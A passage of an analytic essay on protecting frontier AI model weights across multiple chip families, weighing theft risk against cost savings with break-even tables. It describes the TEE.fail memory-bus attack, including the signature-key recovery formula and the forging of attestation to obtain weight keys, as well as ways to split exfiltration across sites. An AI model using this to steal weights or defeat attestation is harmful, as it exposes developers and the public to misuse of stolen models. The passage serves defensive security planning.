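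A key-release policy can enforce such a restriction. If the policy for a developer's best model lists only Nvidia measurements, a TPU host can't decrypt that model even if someone copies the encrypted file onto it. In the second example above, keeping the best model on two of the 1 percent stacks would lower its risk from 12.7 to 2.0 percent. So a model is roughly as safe as the least secure stack that can obtain its key, if no readable copies exist elsewhere. The machines that convert the weights for each chip do hold readable copies, at least for a while.

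The restriction removes much of the benefit of having extra chip families. The best model can't use idle chips on the other stacks, and the developer can't credibly threaten to move it to another supplier. When chips are short, someone will propose a temporary exception. elsiejang1 expects the restriction to get harder to maintain as fleets become more varied. That seems right, especially for a company that tells investors its chips are interchangeable.

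Restricting a model to certain buildings is harder than restricting it to certain chips. A standard attestation report identifies the processor and the software, but not the building they are in. A stolen Blackwell server could therefore produce evidence as valid as that from a server in a guarded data centre.

### Attacks that attestation doesn't stop

Attestation proves that the approved software is running, but that software can still have flaws. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code, dishonest key administrators, side channels and physical attacks as threats that confidential computing doesn't protect against. If a protected server runs a flawed version of vLLM, an attacker can use a malicious request to take it over from the inside, where the weights are readable. The attacker then only has to get the weights out, which is easier if they also control the host.

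Side channels are indirect signs of what a protected program is doing, such as the time an operation takes or the length of an encrypted message. elsiejang1 notes that Nvidia's H100 leaves some control data unencrypted and that the timing of memory transfers could leak information. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a leak between isolated partitions of Nvidia's GH200, through the hardware that moves memory pages. The paper covers partitioning, not the confidential mode, and its reviewers wanted stronger attacks, such as recovering a language model's inputs or outputs. Leaks like these look more dangerous for users' conversations or a short key than for terabytes of weights.

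Physical attacks are the more serious problem. Researchers used to estimate that equipment for spying on a server's memory cost about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic.

They never had to break the encryption itself. Intel's and AMD's processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. When a processor signs a document, it uses a secret random number a few bits at a time to look up entries in a table. The researchers recorded what each table entry looked like in encrypted form, then watched which entries the processor read. With a 16-entry table, for example, each read reveals four bits, and 64 reads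 reveal a whole 256-bit number. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the private signing key from the finished signature:

private key = (s × k − h) ÷ r

Here k is the secret number, r and s are the two halves of the signature, and h is the hash of the signed document. (The calculation uses remainders after dividing by a fixed public number.)

The team used this method to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign false reports for machines that had no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads without protection while still passing Nvidia's checks.

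The trick wouldn't work well on the weights directly, because it relies on recognising a small set of repeated values. But a thief with one compromised Intel machine could forge a report that matched an approved image and use it to ask the developer's key service for the data key. The machine could be anywhere and need never have been part of the developer's fleet. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, which the design allows developers to keep in less protected storage.

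Neither vendor plans to fix this in current chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a mitigation for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update can't change how its processors encrypt memory.

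TEE.fail affects several chip families in a mixed fleet because Nvidia's confidential mode depends on Intel's or AMD's CPU protection, bridged AMD GPUs depend on AMD's, and Google uses AMD's for the servers in front of its TPUs. On AMD's newest processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they reported forged attestations only for Intel. Amazon's Nitro attestations have a separate root of trust, so nobody could forge them with a stolen Intel key. The researchers didn't test Nitro, and outsiders can't buy the hardware to test it themselves.

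A large developer can defend itself better than most users of this technology, because it knows where its machines should be. Chuang and colleagues suggest that key services release secrets only to particular processors in known, guarded buildings. A thief then couldn't get the secrets by sending a forged report from their own machine. Every cloud company would have to give the developer an accurate list of its processors and update it whenever a technician replaces one. This defense wouldn't stop a technician who attached the circuit board to a machine already on the list.

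## The cost of another hardened stack against what it saves

A developer can roughly estimate what it would save by adding a chip family, but nobody has measured how much the extra software stack adds to the risk of weight theft, so any comparison has to use assumed risks. The comparison below supposes that the developer hardens the stack by reviewing, restricting, monitoring and patching every layer to prevent theft.

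### Adding up the risk

If thefts through different stacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

combined risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the yearly chance of a theft through one stack.

| Stacks | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Three at 1 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Four at 1 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Three at 1 percent and a newer one at 3 percent | 5.9 percent |
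| Four at 1 percent, with half of each stack's risk coming from flaws they all share | 2.5 percent |
| Four at 1 percent, with all of the risk coming from one shared flaw | About 1 percent |

A fourth stack adds almost no risk in the last case, because anyone who can break into it could already have broken into the other three. Real stacks share some flaws but not all, so the added risk is probably somewhere in the middle of the table.

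The formula can also understate the risk of adding a stack. It assumes the old stacks stay as secure as they were, but the same security team now has more to look after. If that raises the risk of each of the first three stacks from 1 to 1.2 percent, adding a fourth at 1 percent brings the total risk to 4.5 percent instead of 3.9 percent.

Past leaks are only a crude check on these numbers. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked permanently. If there were about ten leading developers in the three years before that, the rate was 3 to 7 percent per developer per year. But the leaked models, from Meta and Mistral, got out through people who had legitimate copies, not through a break-in to a serving stack. The count would also miss any weights that a spy copied without being detected.

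### A worked break-even

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers took less than a third of that, or at most about $6 billion a year at that rate. This annual estimate is probably too low for late 2026, because spending was rising quickly. Forlini puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first.

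Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on serving and moves a quarter of the work to a chip that is 20 percent cheaper per token. It saves $300 million a year. Suppose also that staff and hardening for the new stack cost $100 million a year, which would cover 50 people at $1 million each, 3 percent of the new chips set aside for testing ($36 million), and some outside audits. The developer gains $200 million a year, as long as nobody steals the weights.

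The gain disappears if the expected loss from theft is just as large:

break-even loss = (saving − cost of the stack) ÷ added yearly risk

If the new stack adds one percentage point of risk, the break-even loss is $200 million ÷ 0.01, or $20 billion. The developer should add the stack only if it thinks a theft would cost less than that. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

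Every input is debatable, so the next table changes them one at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving bill | $6 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| | | $12 billion | $50 billion |
| Share of work moved | 25 percent | 10 percent | $2 billion |
| | | 50 percent | $50 billion |
| Price advantage | 20 percent | 10 percent | $5 billion |
| | | 30 percent | $35 billion |
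| Yearly cost of the stack | $100 million | $50 million | $25 billion |
| | | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Added risk | 1 point | 0.1 points | $200 billion |
| | | 3 points | $7 billion |

The added risk of theft matters most, more than the cost of the stack, but it is the estimate with the least evidence behind it. Spending another $50 million a year on hardening would make the stack a better bet if it cut that risk from 1 point to 0.7. The stack is a poor bet for small fleets, because a developer that would move only a tenth of its work would barely cover the stack's cost, even before counting any theft.

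Hardening can also slow the chips down, as Yin and Wang's tests of Nvidia's confidential mode showed. One model ran 9 percent slower even after tuning. If a similar protection slows the new stack by that much and the old stack runs without one, a chip that was 20 percent cheaper becomes only 12 percent cheaper for the same work, and the break-even loss falls to about $8 billion. At a 27 percent slowdown, the new chip is more expensive than the old one. If both stacks use confidential mode and slow down equally, the new chip stays 20 percent cheaper.

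The calculation leaves out the cost of the initial port. If the port cost $200 million, as in the earlier bargaining example, and the developer spread that over four years, the gain would fall by $50 million a year. The break-even would then be $15 billion.

### When the chips are extra capacity

The comparison so far assumes that the new chips only replace others the developer could have bought. Anthropic uses several chip families mainly because it can't get enough chips of any one kind, and in that case a new family brings in revenue that the developer would otherwise have lost.

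Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, including training, in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1.2 billion of extra capacity would bring in about $2.5 billion. After paying for the chips and the $100 million stack, the developer would keep $1.2 billion. The break-even loss would then be $120 billion, six times the earlier figure.

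That is close to an upper limit, because it ignores sales costs and assumes that the next dollar of capacity earns as much as the average one. It also assumes that the only alternative is to turn customers away, but a company can pay more for compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. It used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, almost as much as its entire computing bill for the previous quarter, and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

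Anthropic hasn't said how much more. If short-term capacity cost 50 percent more than the new chips, the same capacity would cost $1.8 billion instead of $1.2 billion. The new family would then save $600 million a year, and the break-even would be $50 billion. A shortage is therefore a much stronger reason to add another family than a lower price is.

But a shortage can end long before the developer retires the extra stack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects its own leased data centres to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. A developer that added a chip family when the break-even was $120 billion could see that figure fall back to $20 billion a few years later, while its contracts still oblige it to pay for the chips. It should probably decide in advance when it would stop putting its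 best weights on them.

### Who pays for a theft

A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it loses money indirectly, through customers who leave, competitors who learn from the model, and lawsuits. Suppose a theft costs Anthropic a tenth of a year's revenue. At the third quarter's revenue rate, that would be $6.8 billion, well below $20 billion, so a manager who cared only about profit would add the stack.

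The rest of the world could lose much more. A stolen model runs without the filters and monitoring that its developer uses to prevent misuse. In this example, adding the stack is bad for society if the average theft does more than about $13 billion of harm to outsiders. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the thief causes a $13 trillion disaster would bring the average to that level.

Anthropic warns of dangers on this scale in its prospectus, which says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its directors therefore have a reason to count harm to outsiders, but no agreed way to put a price on it. RAND argues that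 policymakers need to be able to discuss these choices with developers, because one security team's peculiar view could affect far more than its own company.

The strength of freely available models limits the harm from stolen weights. If anyone can download a similar model six months later, the thief gains only a six-month head start. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in cyberattack skills since 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. But it cautioned that they might take longer to match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

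A six-month head start could also matter more than it used to. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. A government that stole a model with that ability could use it to build better ones, so the head start might grow instead of shrinking.

### Controls that cover every chip

Some protections work the same way on any chip that holds the weights, so a developer pays most of their cost once. The developer has to rebuild others for each chip family.

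| Control | What a new chip family requires |
|---|---|
| Outbound bandwidth limits | The same system, with exceptions for deliveries of converted weights |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | The same rule, with more requests |
| Software allowlist | The same system, with new entries for drivers, compilers and debugging tools |
| Attestation | New checking software and reference values |
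| Tests for tampering | New reference results |
| Review of compilers and kernels | Mostly new work, by people who know the toolchain |
| Driver and firmware updates | Entirely new work |

The controls at the top of the table deserve money first, as a simple example shows. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance each year of breaking into any given stack, and then a one-in-ten chance of getting the weights out unnoticed. The yearly risk of unnoticed theft is then 1 percent for each stack and 3.9 percent for four combined. Halving the chance of a break-in on the newest stack alone lowers the combined risk to 3.5 percent, and halving it on all four lowers it to 2.0 percent. But if tighter limits on outgoing data cut the chance of getting the weights out unnoticed to one in fifty, the combined risk falls to 0.8 percent, and a fifth stack would add only 0.2 points. With 0.2 points of added risk,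 the break-even loss in the original example is $100 billion.

The drawback is that every stack then depends on the same barrier, so a fault in the bandwidth limits would expose all of them at once.

Anthropic described its version of these controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard called ASL-3. It had put more than 100 controls in place, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights, stricter procedures for changing software, and a list of approved programs that computers could run. Its bandwidth limits, which it called "preliminary", were meant to block suspicious traffic when unusual amounts of data left the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits so strict that even a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to get a model out before being noticed.

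In its full report, Anthropic admitted that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". The standard is also meant to stop only sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government, a narrower target than "hardened" might suggest. That same month, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets these standards, to exclude sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new exclusion is a significant gap for a company with four chip families, since each family brings more specialists, some of whom work for the vendor.

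Little public evidence shows how the controls have changed since then. The policy was still in force in November 2026, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the size of its bandwidth limits or said whether they are still preliminary, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

A limit on outgoing data gives less protection as the number of sites grows, even if it doesn't depend on the chip. Suppose a thief can take one gigabyte a day out of a data centre without triggering an alarm. Copying the 500-gigabyte version of the example model from one site would take 500 days. A thief with access to four sites could copy a different quarter from each and finish in 125 days. The developer therefore needs one limit for the whole fleet, which is harder to enforce when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX run the buildings.

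The machines that convert the weights are another weak point. They have to send terabytes to every chip family whenever a model changes, so they need an exemption from any strict limit on outbound data. A thief who controlled one of them could try to hide a stolen copy among the legitimate deliveries. Encrypting each delivery for its destination and blocking the machines from sending data anywhere else would make that much harder.

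### Switching off a compromised family

Being able to switch off one chip family and keep serving from the others could be worth roughly $130 million a year to a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This assumes that a serious flaw would otherwise force the developer to shut down for a week every ten years, losing $1.3 billion each time.

Using more chip families doesn't automatically lower this average. Suppose the developer splits its work evenly among four families, and each has to be shut down for a week once a decade. The developer then has four times as many shutdowns, but each affects only a quarter of the work, so it still loses an average of $130 million a year.

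The benefit comes from having other chips that can run the work. Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research, so it could pause some experiments and use those chips for customers. That works only if the research chips belong to a family without the flaw and the converted weights are ready to load. If both conditions hold, the developer could avoid nearly the whole $130 million, and the break-even loss in the original example would rise from $20 billion to $33 billion. Most of that benefit comes from the second family, and a third or fourth adds much less because the developer already has an alternative.

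The outage cost could be lower than this, since subscribers don't usually get refunds for every day of an outage. It could be higher if hospitals or large companies cancelled their contracts after a week without service.

Spare chip families can also help to prevent theft. An engineer who suspects a break-in on the only stack has to choose between shutting down the whole service and letting a possible theft continue. With three other stacks available, switching one off on suspicion is much easier to justify. This works best with strict bandwidth limits. If they stretch a theft to 125 days and the developer acts on day 20, the thief has only 16 percent of the weights. If a theft takes an hour, the spare stacks keep the service running but don't protect the weights.

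### Keeping the best models on fewer stacks

Key-release rules can confine the most capable models to the best-protected stacks and let other models run on any stack. Anthropic has already protected some models more strictly than others, introducing ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 after all its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2.

The cost depends on how far demand for the best model exceeds the capacity of the approved stacks. Suppose the best model accounts for 60 percent of the work, but the approved stacks have only half of the chips. A sixth of the demand for the best model then goes unserved, while a tenth of the fleet sits idle on the other stacks. With a $6 billion serving bill, the idle chips cost $600 million a year, three times what the new stack was supposed to gain. If the best model accounted for only 45 percent of the work, the restriction would cost nothing on an average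 day and cause shortages only at peak hours.

Researchers could use the idle chips, but not for experiments on the best model. The developer could also raise the price of the best model or steer customers with easy questions to a smaller one, though its sales team will dislike all three options.

A cheaper option is to start a new model on the two best-protected stacks and move it to the others once a better model replaces it. By then, open-weight models may have most of the same dangerous abilities, so a theft would do less harm. The engineers would also get several extra months to port and test the model. If the newest stack carries a 3 percent risk of theft, using it breaks even only if a theft would cost about $7 billion or less, but the model at risk would now be last year's.

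This arrangement is weaker when a developer builds a new model by further training an old one, because the old model's stolen weights would give a thief a good starting point for copying the new model. The developer should also count how many of its customers still use older models. If almost all of them switch within weeks of a release, the less protected stacks will serve little traffic.

### What AI does to both sides

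These examples treat the risk of theft as fixed, but AI is changing it quickly. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute hadn't planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. No model had completed even the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

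GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a leading AI developer has people watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that public users face. A real thief would also have to get hundreds of gigabytes of weights out. Still, at $50 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $50,000, which a fairly small criminal group could afford.

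The evidence from real software is similar but less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in a set of tests on real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. Attacking an unfamiliar accelerator with closed firmware might belong in that tier for now. But AI models can learn an obscure toolchain much faster than most people can, so a developer shouldn't count on obscurity to protect its TPU or Trainium stacks for long.

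Attackers are already using these tools. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers who can try every known weakness with little effort are a particular danger to a minor stack that is a few months behind on patches.

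Defenders benefit from AI too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, and that the head of the NCSC said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". An AI developer could use its own models to review a new toolchain, write the attestation checks and retest kernels after each update. That could considerably reduce the stack's $100 million cost.

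Installing many security fixes still takes work. If updates arrive weekly and engineers have to retest each one on every chip family, they run 52 rounds of testing a year with one family and 208 with four. AI can do much of the testing, but somebody has to decide whether to install an update that fixes a flaw but makes the model 5 percent slower.

David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. His argument fits a company serving millions of users. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the machine it is trying to break into. If the company's own agent wrongly shuts down a thousand accelerators, it causes an outage, so the company will want a person to approve the decision first, which takes time.

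In the original example, suppose AI halves the cost of the stack to $50 million but doubles the added risk to 2 percentage points. The break-even loss falls from $20 billion to $12.5 billion. If AI halves both the cost and the added risk, the break-even loss rises to $50 billion. Cheaper engineering helps the developer in either case, but it can't make up for a large increase in risk.

AI will probably help defenders least with the closed parts of each stack. A developer's models may find a flaw in an accelerator's firmware, but only the vendor can fix it, and until then a thief whose models find the same flaw can exploit it.
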